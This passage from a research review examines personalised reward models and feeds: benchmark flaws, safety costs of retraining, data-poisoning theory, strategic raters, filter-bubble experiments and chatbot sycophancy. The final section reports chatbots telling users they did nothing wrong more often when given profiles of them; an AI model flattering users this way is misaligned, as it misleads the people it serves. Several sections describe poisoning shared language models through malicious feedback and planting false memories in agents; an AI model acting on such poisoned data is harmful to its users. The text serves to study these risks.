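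Data from Chatbot Arena suggest that a shared score often works well for active users of a general chatbot site. The shared model predicted about 80% of their choices, which left less room for improvement. Xu and colleagues' method gained nearly 3 points, but the test covered only 38 people, some of them new to the model, and results varied by a similar amount between runs.

Xu and colleagues also reversed a growing share of the training labels for one set of simulated users. PerSPL outperformed Meta Reward Modeling at every share, with its largest lead, 6.7 points, at half. But when half the labels are reversed, they carry no information about anyone's preferences, so that lead cannot come from learning preferences better.

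### Tests without the users' own judgments

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built the *Personalized RewardBench* test from people's written needs instead of their ratings. They took questions from an existing collection that lists what each asker wanted an answer to cover. For each question, the language model Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered those points and another that avoided them.

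Five annotators and a final checker reviewed all 2,830 pairs. They sent 156 pairs back for rewriting in the first round and 26 in the second. On a five-point scale, the preferred answers averaged 4.8–4.9 for meeting the asker's needs and the rejected ones 1.4–1.5. Both kinds of answer scored well for accuracy and relevance.

Gemini 3 Flash achieved the best accuracy, 75.94% on lifestyle questions, without any information about the asker. It beat chance because many personal needs are also things most people want. The annotators had also rated the rejected answers 0.4–0.7 points less helpful. Simple classifiers that used only stylistic features, such as sentence length and punctuation, were right 61–65% of the time.

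When Gemini 3 Flash received the list of needs, its accuracy rose by more than 20 points, to 98–99%. A system that inferred those needs could gain that much on this test. But near-perfect accuracy is unsurprising, because both answers were written using the same list. The result also doesn't measure how consistently the askers would have chosen between the answers, because they never saw them.

Models fine-tuned for personalisation did worse, at 49–68% in the main comparison. The test has only one question per user, so these models could not learn from a user's earlier comparisons as their designers intended. The researchers had to adapt the models and train them on Chatbot Arena data. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of how the models would perform with a returning user.

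*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) tested whether personalised methods can find the best of 64 answers written for a user, scoring each answer by how much its word sequences overlapped with text the user had written. On reviews from Amazon, Yelp and Google, a language-model judge given a persona captured only 1–2% of the available gain over a single random answer, and the same kind of judge did no worse without the persona.

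Replacing a user's fitted weights or past examples with a stranger's also made almost no difference to the trained methods. They seem to have learned what a good match looks like in general, but very little about each person. One reason may be that the model was given the user's profile before it wrote any of the 64 answers, so the answers were already personalised.

Word overlap mainly measures style. *PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) similarly trained a model to recognise text that resembles an author's own writing. The standard test used only five authors whom the model had not seen in training, and nobody asked them which texts they preferred. A person who writes curt emails may still want long, patient explanations from a chatbot. Matching someone's style also doesn't show whether the system understands their religious or political values.

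### The cost to safety and reasoning

Retraining a reward model on users' preferences can damage its other abilities. Dong and colleagues call this a "personalization tax" and report falls of up to 20% on tests of safety and reasoning. Their original reward model scored 92% for safety and 84% for reasoning. When they trained a separate model for each person on P-SOUPS, the average scores were 82% and 77%. The averages were 88% and 83% after training on PersonalLLM, and hardly changed from the original scores after training on TL;DR.

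The name overstates the role of personalisation. A shared model trained on the same P-SOUPS data fell further, to 70% for safety and 58% for reasoning. The main cause was probably retraining on conflicting preferences, and giving each user a separate model seems to have limited the damage. The largest falls also came from simulated users with extreme disagreements. All these scores are for reward models, so they indicate a risk for chatbots trained with those models but don't measure how unsafe the chatbots would become.

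### Whether people prefer personalised answers

Predicting a person's choices is useful only if it leads to answers they prefer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own questions. The same chatbot wrote both answers, but it had access to stored information about the user for only one.

With ordinary instructions, people preferred the answer that used personal details 38.7% of the time and the answer that didn't 41.9% of the time, and otherwise rated them about the same. When the instructions encouraged the chatbot to use personal details whenever it could, the impersonal answer's lead grew to 49.3% against 34.6%. When the chatbot was told to use them only where they would clearly help, people preferred the personalised answer by 43.3% to 40.6%.

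The choice of chatbot mattered more. With ordinary instructions, people preferred personalised answers from GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5, but preferred impersonal answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro by about two to one. The researchers picked the questions where personal information changed the answer most, so the results don't describe a typical conversation.

Automated judges favoured the personalised answers much more often than people did, so a developer who relied on them would overestimate the benefit. The researchers then trained a model to predict people's choices from 12 features, such as the relevance of the personal details. The model used the same weights for everyone and predicted 72.8% of strong preferences among people it had not seen in training, compared with 59.6% for a language-model judge. By the earlier calculation, the 74% repeat rate for strong preferences means the highest achievable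 accuracy is 74–85%. Giving each person their own weights could therefore add at most about 12 percentage points.

### Measuring disagreement properly

A better study would ask the same people to judge the same pairs again after a few days and after several months. Changes in their answers after a few days would mainly be noise, while a further fall in agreement after several months would suggest that their preferences had changed. A personal score should reflect changes in preference but not noise.

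Participants should judge answers to their own questions, because people give less stable opinions on matters they care little about. But if everyone rates different pairs of answers, their choices can't be compared, so a study would also need some pairs that all participants rate and then rate again later. Community Alignment has overlapping ratings on a large scale, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* has repeated ratings from ten people, but separating disagreement from noise requires both kinds of rating for the same pairs.

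Suppose people repeat their own choice 70% of the time and match another person's choice 65% of the time. The chance of choosing a given answer varies between people with a standard deviation of only 16 percentage points. If they match another person's choice just 50% of the time, the standard deviation is 32 points, and personalisation can gain much more. Researchers would need to calculate these rates separately for tone, length and values, because a single average could hide wide disagreement about religion if people mostly agree about formatting.

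Such a study need not be very large. If 200 people each judged 20 pairs twice, the margin of error on self-consistency would fall from about 11 percentage points to 1.5. The true margin would be somewhat larger because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other. The same people could then choose blind between an answer selected by a shared score and one selected by their personal score.

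## Whether personalisation protects against dishonest ratings

A personalised system has to tolerate unusual opinions, so it also tolerates false ratings that could pass for them. But personalisation protects users too, because the more a user's scores depend on their own ratings, the less anyone else can change them. Which effect is stronger depends mostly on how many ratings the user has given and how much honest people disagree.

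### The protection in a user's own ratings

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) study both effects together in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*. Licchavi guarantees that active users recover their own preferences if they honestly give enough ratings. The paper shows that this guarantee also holds when the penalty for differences between personal and shared models is squared.

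The number of ratings a user needs can depend on what other users have submitted, so an attacker may be able to raise it by submitting more extreme ratings. Whether this works depends on the penalty for differing from the shared score. Suppose a user's true opinion of a video is 0, their ratings average 0, and an attacker has moved the shared score ρ far from 0. With *m* ratings from the user, the system chooses the personal score θ that minimises *m*θ²/2 plus the penalty. The table compares a squared penalty, 5(θ − ρ)², with a capped one, 10|θ − ρ|, whose pull on θ never exceeds 10 units.

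| Ratings from the user | Personal score, squared penalty, ρ = 50 | Personal score, squared penalty, ρ = 1,000 | Personal score, capped penalty, either ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.5 | 909 | 10 |
| 10 | 25 | 500 | 1 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 91 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 9.9 | 0.01 |

Under both penalties, a user's own ratings eventually outweigh an attacker's influence. With the squared penalty, though, the attacker can cancel the effect of a user's extra ratings by pushing the shared score further. With the capped penalty, pushing it further has no added effect, and a user with 100 ratings is almost immune.

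Personal models can help protect against dishonest ratings even when all honest users would agree on the right answers. Qiao (2018), in *Do Outliers Ruin Collaboration?*, gives a simple proof. Suppose two users label the same recording differently, one of them is lying, and nobody else has heard it. A single classifier can match only one of their labels, which may not be the honest user's. Separate classifiers can give each user the label they supplied, so the liar harms nobody else.

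Honest users can still save a lot of work by sharing data. Ignoring constants, Qiao's method needs about η*n* + ln *n* times as much data as one user learning alone, where *n* is the number of users and η is the share who are dishonest. With 1,000 users, 10 of them dishonest, that is about 17 times as much, compared with 1,000 times if all users learned separately. But the method searches through possible sets of honest users, which would take far too long with 1,000 users. It also assumes that honest users never disagree about a label, so it does not apply to matters of taste.

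*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* proposes a protocol for people deciding whom to deal with. The protocol's guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, including groups with incompatible preferences. It limits the damage each malicious user can do, but an attacker with a thousand accounts could still do up to a thousand times as much damage as an attacker with one.

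### How one participant can move a shared model

A squared penalty makes the shared score an average of the personal ones. If ten honest users have scores of 0 and an attacker wants the shared score to be 5, they only have to make their own score 55. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, one participant can move a shared model with a squared penalty to any target.

In linear regression, an attacker needs only one invented data point. That point becomes more extreme as the number of users grows, so a basic outlier check could catch it. The attacker can avoid the check by submitting many ordinary-looking points instead, but the number needed grows with the square of the number of users.

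A capped penalty works more like a median. If the ten honest scores are all 0, the attacker's one unit of pull cannot outweigh the other ten, so the shared score stays at 0. If the honest scores are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, the attacker can move the shared score anywhere between 5 and 6, but no further.

### False data can do as much as tampering

Users' devices often do part of the training. Each device computes a proposed change to the shared model, called a gradient, and sends it to a central server. Research on Byzantine participants assumes that an attacker can send any gradient. Critics considered this unrealistic, because the attacker would have to tamper with the software, and many of the machines belong to trusted organisations.

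Farhadkhani and colleagues answer this criticism with an equivalence theorem. If an attacker can steer the shared model to a target by sending arbitrary gradients that eventually converge, they can also bring the model as close as they like to that target by running the official software on false data. The converse also holds.

The proof first shows that gradients that converge have the same effect as a participant whose personal model stays fixed at a chosen point and pulls from there. It then shows that an attacker can get the system to learn that personal model. Under the guarantee for active users, the system learns any set of preferences from enough ratings consistent with them, so the guarantee that protects honest users also works for an attacker who pretends to have unusual preferences.

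Checking that devices run the right software therefore doesn't rule out dishonest ratings. An attacker can hand over all their data, show that every calculation was correct and claim that their ratings are sincere, and nobody can disprove that claim if the question has no agreed answer.

The theorem requires a convex training problem, in which any locally best solution is also best overall. Linear and logistic regression satisfy this, but deep neural networks do not. Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that the theory still essentially applies when developers train only a network's last layer.

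The attack was tested on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with ten honest users who had 6,000 images each. One attacker wanted the shared model to read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on, with 9 becoming 0. The attacker succeeded with false gradients under a squared penalty but failed under a capped one. Under the squared penalty, the attacker also achieved the full relabelling with false data alone, using 2,000 images against the honest users' combined 60,000.

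Many of these images had pixel values that no real picture could have, so a simple check would have caught them. A version with only valid pixel values worked equally well but needed much more data. The experiment shows that a squared penalty is dangerous, but it is an easy test of the capped penalty because the honest users all agreed about what the digits were.

### Why disagreement gives attackers cover

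When honest people disagree, even the best rule has limits. Farhadkhani and colleagues ask how closely any rule can match the average of honest users' preferences when *F* of the *N* raters are dishonest and the honest ones have given as many ratings as anyone could want. They measure the error as a fraction of the largest disagreement between two honest users. No rule can guarantee anything if half the raters are dishonest. With fewer, no rule can guarantee an error below

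*F* / (*N* − *F*)

With 10 dishonest raters in 100, this is 10/90, or one ninth. With 25, it is one third.

Suppose 90 of 100 raters say 0 and 10 say 1, and the operator knows that up to 10 are lying. If the liars are the 10 who said 1, the honest raters all agree and the result should be exactly 0. If the liars are instead 10 of those who said 0, the honest raters are 80 people at 0 and 10 at 1, and the result should be their average, one ninth. The ratings are identical in both cases, so a rule that gets the first case right must be wrong by one ninth in the second. If 50 say 0 and 50 say 1, and either half could be lying, the right answer could be 0 or 1, and no rule can determine which from the ratings.

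Collecting more ratings doesn't help, because the limit depends on the share of dishonest raters, not on the amount of data. The limit describes the worst case, and many attacks will do less damage. It applies to estimates of the honest average. An operator could aim for the median instead, but a few votes can swing a median when opinion is evenly split, as in the earlier example of five raters at 0 and five at 10.

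This makes pooled answers most vulnerable to dishonest ratings on contested moral questions. Suppose people rate the acceptability of eating meat from 0 to 100, and honest answers cover the whole scale. If 10 of 100 raters are dishonest, no rule can guarantee an error below 11 points. If 25 are dishonest, that limit rises to 33 points. If people instead rate cruelty for fun and honest answers run only from 0 to 5, the limits are 0.6 and 1.7 points.

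An operator who discards the most unusual answers to a moral question may be discarding the sincere views of a minority. Personal scores avoid this problem when each user can have a different answer, such as whether their feed shows recipes with meat. They do not help when a decision applies to everybody, such as whether to remove a post as hate speech. For those decisions, checking identities to reduce the share of dishonest raters is safer than trying to recognise dishonesty in the ratings.

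El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) extend this argument to language models in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*. People would complete the sentence "the greatest of all time tennis player is" with different names, so training a model on many people's writing means accepting conflicting data, in which malicious contributions are hard to spot. They conclude that large models trained on such data cannot be both highly accurate and secure.

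That conclusion goes further than the theorems it relies on, which concern the worst case when estimating an average. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue, plausibly but without proof, that training a large model securely is unlikely to be easier than estimating an average securely.

They also point out that people with identical preferences look different when they have supplied little data. If a model estimates *d* numbers from *m* observations of a user, the typical error is proportional to √(*d*/*m*). With 32 weights, as in Barreto and colleagues' reward-feature model, this error would be four times larger after 8 observations than after 128. Attackers can therefore hide more easily among users who have given few ratings, even if those users all agree.

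### Whether personalisation and robustness go together

In *Personalized and Resilient Distributed Learning Through Opinion Dynamics*, Ballotta, Bastianello and colleagues (2025) argue that personalisation and resistance to attack have an "affinity". Participants have a reason to rely less on others if they want a model suited to their own data, or if they suspect that some of the others are malicious.

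Ballotta and colleagues borrow from the Friedkin-Johnsen model of how opinions change, in which people listen to their neighbours but remain partly attached to their initial view. Each participant trains one model alone and another with their neighbours, then averages the two, with the collaboration level as the weight on the second. Ballotta and colleagues prove a limit on the damage from attackers that is proportional to this level. Lowering the level from 1 to 0.75 therefore lowers the limit by a quarter, and attackers have no effect when the level is 0.

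In a simulation of 100 participants learning to read MNIST digits, 10 of whom were malicious, partial collaboration beat both full collaboration and working alone. When each participant's data lacked five of the ten digits, a collaboration level of 0.75 did clearly better than either extreme. This agrees with Allouah and colleagues' finding that a user should rarely collaborate fully when some participants are malicious.

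Raynal and Troncoso (2024), in *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning*, are much more pessimistic. They argue that methods that try to filter out malicious updates either leave participants with little to learn from one another or leave them exposed to those updates.

Some filters accept an update only if it is close to a reference point, such as the participant's own update. A strict limit on that distance excludes attackers, but also honest people who know something new. A loose limit admits both, and an attacker can then make many small changes that add up over many rounds of training. Other filters test whether an update improves the model's accuracy on the participant's own data, so they depend on the quality of that data. Participants with very little data need other people's updates most but cannot judge them well.

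Raynal and Troncoso tested three distance-based filters on MNIST with 18 honest participants and 2 attackers. When the honest participants had different kinds of data, none of the filters let them learn anything, but the attackers still moved the model towards their target. With similar data, the honest participants learned, but the attackers made progress too. When Raynal and Troncoso varied the limit on one filter, a strict limit stopped both learning and attack within 50 rounds, while a limit ten times looser allowed fast learning but gave the attackers almost complete control.

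In another test, ten participants, two of them malicious, trained a model to predict diabetes. Its error rate under attack was 32%, as good as the best result in the study that Raynal and Troncoso were reproducing. But the model had learned to predict that no patient had diabetes, which was correct for 68% of them, so a good average error rate does not rule out a successful attack.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they assume different kinds of attackers and set different standards for success. Ballotta and colleagues' attackers add random noise of limited size to what they send, whereas Raynal and Troncoso's can see other people's updates and steer towards a target. Ballotta and colleagues want participants to do better than they would with either full collaboration or none, while Raynal and Troncoso ask whether participants can eliminate the risk of manipulation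 and still learn from others.

Partial collaboration can pass the easier test but fail the harder one. It reduces the influence of both attackers and helpful users, which is worthwhile for someone with a reasonable amount of data but not for someone with almost none. Neither paper includes a test of real differences in taste.

### Incentives to exaggerate

Strategic raters are harder to exclude than fake accounts because they are real people with real preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example with two raters and two possible chatbot answers. The first rater cares only about clarity and the second only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on clarity and 0 on warmth. If both raters are honest, A has a total value of 1 and B has 0.75, so the system chooses A.

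Now the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like clarity. A then appears to be worth nothing to them, so its total falls to 0.5 and the system chooses B. The first rater's satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second rater's falls from 0.5 to 0. The first rater loses nothing by lying because they have no real opinion about warmth.

No voting rule removes this problem in general. Kleine Buening and colleagues' limit of 1/*k* rests on the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s. Under this theorem, when there are three or more possible winners, a rule that does not use chance can prevent voters from gaining by dishonesty only if it always follows one fixed voter.

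Rules that use chance are less restricted. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) characterises strategyproof rules for combining preferences and takes *random dictatorship* as its main example. Such a rule picks one rater at random and selects that person's favourite answer. Raters gain nothing by lying, because their ratings matter only if they are picked, and then honesty gets them exactly what they want. But the rule can't choose a compromise that is nobody's favourite. If each of 100 raters has a favourite answer that nobody else likes at all, and another answer would satisfy everyone 90%, random dictatorship still selects one of the favourites, giving an average satisfaction of 1%.

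Personalisation makes the theorem much less troublesome, because letting one person decide is fair when the decision affects only that person's feed. If a system computes each user's scores from that user's ratings alone, nobody can gain by lying or harm anyone else. The problem returns when the system also uses other people's ratings, and it grows with the collaboration level.

Kleine Buening and colleagues' own method produces a shared result. It takes the median of the weights that raters give each feature of an answer. Because it can only estimate those weights, it considers every combination within their margins of error and chooses the behaviour with the best worst case.

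The method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimates can shift the median and give raters a small reason to lie. The limit on what a liar can gain halves when each rater makes four times as many comparisons. The comparisons must also cover the full range of what the chatbot might do, not just good behaviour, because a lie could push the chatbot in any direction.

This protection comes at a cost in how well the result fits the raters. Suppose two of three raters don't mind whether answers contain tables, and the third, who uses a screen reader, gives avoiding them a weight of 9. The average weight is 3, so avoiding tables would raise average satisfaction. The median is 0, so the method ignores the third rater. Ignoring constants, Kleine Buening and colleagues' limit on the loss of average satisfaction is

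√(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*)

where *d* is the number of features, *k* the number of raters and *n* the number of comparisons each has made. The first term reflects the gap between median and average, and it shrinks only with more raters. The second reflects errors in the estimates. With ten times as many raters, each of them has to make a hundred times as many comparisons to keep it the same. Even if all the raters have identical preferences, the limit is *k* times as high as it would be for one rater. These are upper limits, so the real losses may be smaller, but they suggest that the method suits a few diligent raters better than a large crowd of casual ones.

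Testing a rule is a poor substitute for proving it strategyproof. An and Du describe auction rules learned by neural networks that, during training, seemed to give bidders no reason to lie. A stronger search found profitable lies that the training search had missed.

### What resisting fake ratings costs

Fake ratings were a problem for recommender systems long before chatbots. Michael O'Mahony and colleagues published an attack on collaborative filtering in 2002, and Shyong Lam and John Riedl published *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* in 2004. "Shilling" means posing as a satisfied customer. By 2007, people could buy votes for their articles on Digg, a site that ranked news by user votes.

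Personalised systems were among the most vulnerable to dishonest ratings. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering* shows that nearest-neighbour methods, which recommend whatever the most similar users liked, are highly susceptible to manipulation. These methods give weight to accounts that resemble the user, and a manipulator can make a fake account resemble almost any user.

Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describe the Influence Limiter, a 2007 defence that makes raters earn their influence. For each user, it records how every other person's ratings changed the predictions for that user. When the user later rates the same item, the system checks whether each change made the prediction better or worse. It then limits each rater's influence so that the harm they could do next never exceeds the good they have already done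 plus a small starting allowance of *c*/*n*. An attacker with *n* fake accounts can therefore do no more than *c* of damage in total, however they rate.

Honest newcomers start with the same small allowance as fake accounts, so the system wastes some of their information. If each helpful rating earns as much credit as it put at risk, a rater's allowance doubles each time. With *c* = 1, the allowance takes about 7 doublings to grow from 1/100 to 1, and about 13 from 1/10,000. Protecting against 10,000 fake accounts instead of 100 therefore wastes about twice as much information from each honest rater.

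Resnick and Sami proved that this loss of information is unavoidable. In the worst case, any system with the same protection must discard an amount of information from each honest rater that grows with the logarithm of *n*/*c*. This is because an informed rater and someone guessing at random can look alike until both have rated many items. Because the logarithm has no upper limit, a system that could withstand any number of fake accounts would have to ignore honest raters completely. This result, like Cheng and Friedman's theorem on fake accounts, is a reason to make accounts hard to create.

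The guarantee covers only the immediate effect of each rating. An attacker might also use ratings to mislead the system about items that other people will rate later, and Resnick and Sami left that problem open.

### No tests on personal reward models

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested how poisoning affects personal reward models. The closest research covers either models that all users share or a different part of a personalised system.

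In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), ordinary users who could only write prompts and rate answers made a shared language model repeat false claims to everyone with a small amount of malicious feedback. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, analyse how many false comparisons an attacker would need to teach a shared model a chosen behaviour. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) develops guarantees against attackers who adapt during training, and tests them on a single reward model trained on ratings of helpfulness and correctness.

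*CAPTURE* (2026) studies AI agents that store memories about their users. These agents also have to tell dishonesty from difference, but within one person's history. They must decide whether a surprising new memory reflects a real change in the user's preferences or was planted by an attacker. Checking only where a memory came from worked better than the paper's own method when the source was untrusted, but not when the user and the attacker wrote the same kind of sentence.

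These results do not show how well a personal reward model would resist dishonest ratings. In Barreto and colleagues' model, a new user's weights depend only on that user's comparisons, so dishonest raters can affect the user only through the shared features. This might protect the user well, but false ratings could still stop the model from learning a feature that some users need, such as the use of tables. A useful test would add false ratings to the data used to learn the features, then measure accuracy for new users after 5, 10 and 90 comparisons, with separate results for people with rare preferences.

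### Why newcomers are most exposed

Cold-start users are worst off under almost any of these methods. They rely most on other people's data and have few ratings of their own to offset a corrupted shared score. Raynal and Troncoso's argument applies fully to them because they cannot check the help they receive. The Influence Limiter has the same difficulty, since it learns whom to trust from the user's own later ratings and a newcomer hasn't made any.

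Suppose a system lets one account influence a user if the two agree on at least 80% of the items both have rated. Out of 1,000 accounts that rate at random, about 190 would pass after 5 shared items. After 50 shared items, each account's chance of passing is about 1 in 80,000, so probably none would. An attacker who imitates the user's known tastes would pass much more often than one who guesses.

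The first scores a newcomer sees should therefore come from raters whose identities the operator has checked, even if a larger pool of unchecked raters includes people with more similar tastes. Once the newcomer has rated enough items to test the unchecked raters against, the system can start using their ratings too, although the newcomer will need them less by then.

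## Whether personalisation narrows people's views or flatters them

Users' own ratings help to protect them from dishonest raters, but they also show a system what each user already likes. If the system keeps supplying more of what they like, users may see less of everything else, shift their views towards what they see, or hear only agreement. Field experiments provide little evidence that ranking cuts people off from opposing views. The evidence is stronger that chatbots flatter users more when given more information about them, although the effect depends heavily on the model and the task.

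### The feedback loop

A recommender system learns from ratings, but users can rate only what it shows them. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes how this might polarise people. Users engage with posts that match their politics, and the algorithm counts that engagement as a success and then shows them more posts of the same kind.

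A small initial preference is enough to start the loop. Suppose a site shows a new user 50 political videos and 50 science videos, and the user likes 30 of the political ones and 25 of the science ones. If the site divides the next round in proportion to these likes, about 55% of the videos will be political.

The table shows the share of political videos as this continues. With fixed tastes, the 60% and 50% never change. With shifting tastes, every 10-point rise in the share of political videos makes the user 2 points more likely to like a political video and 2 points less likely to like a science one. In the columns marked "20% random", the site fills a fifth of each round with an even mix of both kinds, whatever the user has liked.

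| Rounds completed | Fixed tastes | Fixed tastes, 20% random | Shifting tastes | Shifting tastes, 20% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 71% | 62% | 79% | 65% |
| 10 | 86% | 65% | 97% | 72% |
| 20 | 97% | 66% | over 99% | 75% |

If the user's tastes stay fixed, the site ends up showing them almost nothing but politics, even though they like science nearly as much. Adding random videos stops the share of politics from growing past about 66%. The user then likes slightly fewer of the videos, about 57 in 100 instead of 60. The site can also detect if the user becomes more interested in science, because at least ten videos in every 100 are still about it.

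Real systems use more complicated rules, but experiments have produced a similar pattern. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) combines a mathematical model of the loop with two controlled experiments. When a ranking was both personalised and rewarded engagement, audiences became more polarised and consumed more ideologically extreme content.

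That result concerns what people chose to consume, which may differ from what they believe. Narrowed exposure is a change in what people see, and changed opinion is a change in what they think or feel. Steering pushes people in a particular direction, such as towards a political party, whether somebody chose that direction or training produced it by accident. People can read a narrow feed for years without changing their minds, and a feed can steer them even if it shows plenty from both sides.

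### The filter-bubble claim

In a 2011 book, the internet activist Eli Pariser popularised the term *filter bubble* for the narrowing of what a person sees when content is ranked to fit their past behaviour. Pariser had noticed that posts from conservative friends were disappearing from his Facebook feed, apparently because he clicked more often on links from liberal ones. He argued that people do not choose a filter bubble and cannot see what it leaves out, whereas readers of a partisan newspaper choose it knowing roughly what it omits.

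The claim that personalisation narrows people's views has two parts, which researchers can test separately. The first is that ranking shows people less from the other side than an unranked feed would. The second is that this makes their views more extreme or makes them more hostile to their opponents. Researchers call this hostility *affective polarisation* and usually measure it by asking people how warmly they feel towards each party on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees.

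The largest early tests took place during the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In experiments with about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, they gave some people a chronological feed for three months. These people saw different content and spent less time on the platforms, but their polarisation and political attitudes did not detectably change. In another experiment, with about 23,000 Facebook users, the researchers cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third, and in a further one they reduced exposure to reshared posts. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, notes that neither change reduced polarisation.

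These results are evidence against the second part of the claim, at least over a few months. But most participants had used ranked feeds for years, so the experiments could not show how ranking affects people who are new to it.

### Switching ranking on and changing what it promotes

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, filled this gap by including people who had been using X's chronological feed. Piccardi and colleagues instead used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in X's ranked feed. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used an extension to test five alternative rankings on three platforms. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, changed the recommendations on a custom-built site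 that showed YouTube videos.

| Study | Sample and length | Change in exposure | Change in attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues, ranking switched on | 1,206 users of X, seven weeks | More conservative and activist posts, less news | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on policy and current events, no change in polarisation |
| Gauthier and colleagues, ranking switched off | 3,759 users of X, seven weeks | The reverse | None detected |
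| Piccardi and colleagues, fewer hostile posts | 727 users of X, seven days | 91% fewer | 2.1 degrees warmer to the other party |
| Piccardi and colleagues, more hostile posts | 529 users of X, seven days | 23% more | 2.5 degrees colder to the other party |
| Stray and colleagues, five rankings combined | 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X, six months | More constructive posts, surprising posts or news | Polarisation down 0.03 standard deviations |
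| Liu and colleagues, one-sided recommendations | Nearly 9,000 people, one session | Large changes in what people watched | Limited effects |

Gauthier and colleagues found that ranking did not hide opposing political views. Conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political content that Democrats saw in the ranked feed and 5.4% in the chronological one. Both shares were low mainly because of whom Democrats followed. Ranking did narrow exposure in another way, by cutting news organisations' share of the feed from 27% to 11%. It also promoted political activists, especially those on the user's own side.

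The average user's opinions moved right, which does not fit the filter-bubble claim either. If ranking simply reinforced existing views, Democrats should have moved left and Republicans right. Among people new to the ranked feed, 41% had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift, but the sample was too small for a reliable comparison between parties. This looks more like steering than narrowing, though the experiment cannot show whether anyone at X intended it, since an algorithm that promotes whatever gets the most engagement could have the same effect.

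Switching the algorithm off had no such effect, probably because it had already influenced whom people followed. Of the users who switched to the ranked feed, 11.7% followed a conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who did not. Posts from these accounts would also appear in a chronological feed, so switching back would not undo the change. This may explain why the 2020 experiments on Meta's platforms found no such effect. Alternatively, people who choose a chronological feed may react differently to ranking. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other characteristics but could not rule out differences in personality.

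The two browser-extension experiments suggest that hostile content matters more than like-minded content. Cutting like-minded posts by a third on Facebook did not change how people felt about the other party, but cutting hostile posts on X changed those feelings within a week. The hostile posts expressed partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices or similar attitudes, and made up about 11% of the average feed. The estimated change was 2.1 degrees, with a margin of error of about 2 degrees either way. Piccardi and colleagues compare it to about three years of rising hostility in the United States.

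In a six-month experiment, Stray and colleagues found that the gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. Such effects can apparently persist, but they don't seem to accumulate. The evidence is fairly weak, because only three of ten planned outcomes changed significantly. The browser extension they used also worked only on desktop computers, so participants could still see ordinary feeds on their phones.

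Liu and colleagues' experiments are the most direct test of one-sided recommendations, but also the shortest. The University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube* reports that people watched for an average of 23 minutes. The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that a single session can radicalise a typical viewer, but weaker evidence about someone who watches one-sided videos every evening for a year.

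Ranking may also narrow attention among the accounts people already follow. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates a switch to a chronological feed. Users retweeted 1.5 fewer posts on average, but spread their retweets more evenly over the accounts they followed. The simulation lets users see only accounts they have retweeted before, so it leaves out the discovery of new accounts, through which ranking had its lasting effect in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment.

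### Chatbots that know their users

A feed selects from what other people have written, but a chatbot can write an answer to please one person, which creates a risk of sycophancy. Researchers have measured sycophancy in several ways, and the resulting scores are not interchangeable.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues at MIT and Penn State, 2025) used real conversations from 38 students at 11 US colleges, who used a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged the person asking to be at fault in all ten. The score is the share of answers that suggest no wrongdoing, so a higher score means more flattery.

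Without any information about the user, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave such answers 30% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 36% and GPT-4.1 Mini 73%. When the researchers added a short profile based on the student's conversations, the rates rose by 45, 33 and 16 percentage points. Adding the conversations themselves raised the rates by only 12, 2 and 4 points. Llama 4 Scout's rate instead rose by 25 points with the conversations and did not change significantly with the profile. GPT-5.1's rate did not change significantly with either.

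Knowledge of the user cannot explain all of this. Unrelated conversations of the same length that contained no information about the student also raised the rate, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The profile also came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the personal details.

The students also rated, on a four-point scale, how closely explanations of political issues matched their own views. Giving a model their past conversations made no significant difference overall. The match was a quarter to half a point higher when a model could describe a student's politics very accurately than when it made no guess. Whether this closer match is a fault or a success depends on the purpose of the personalisation.

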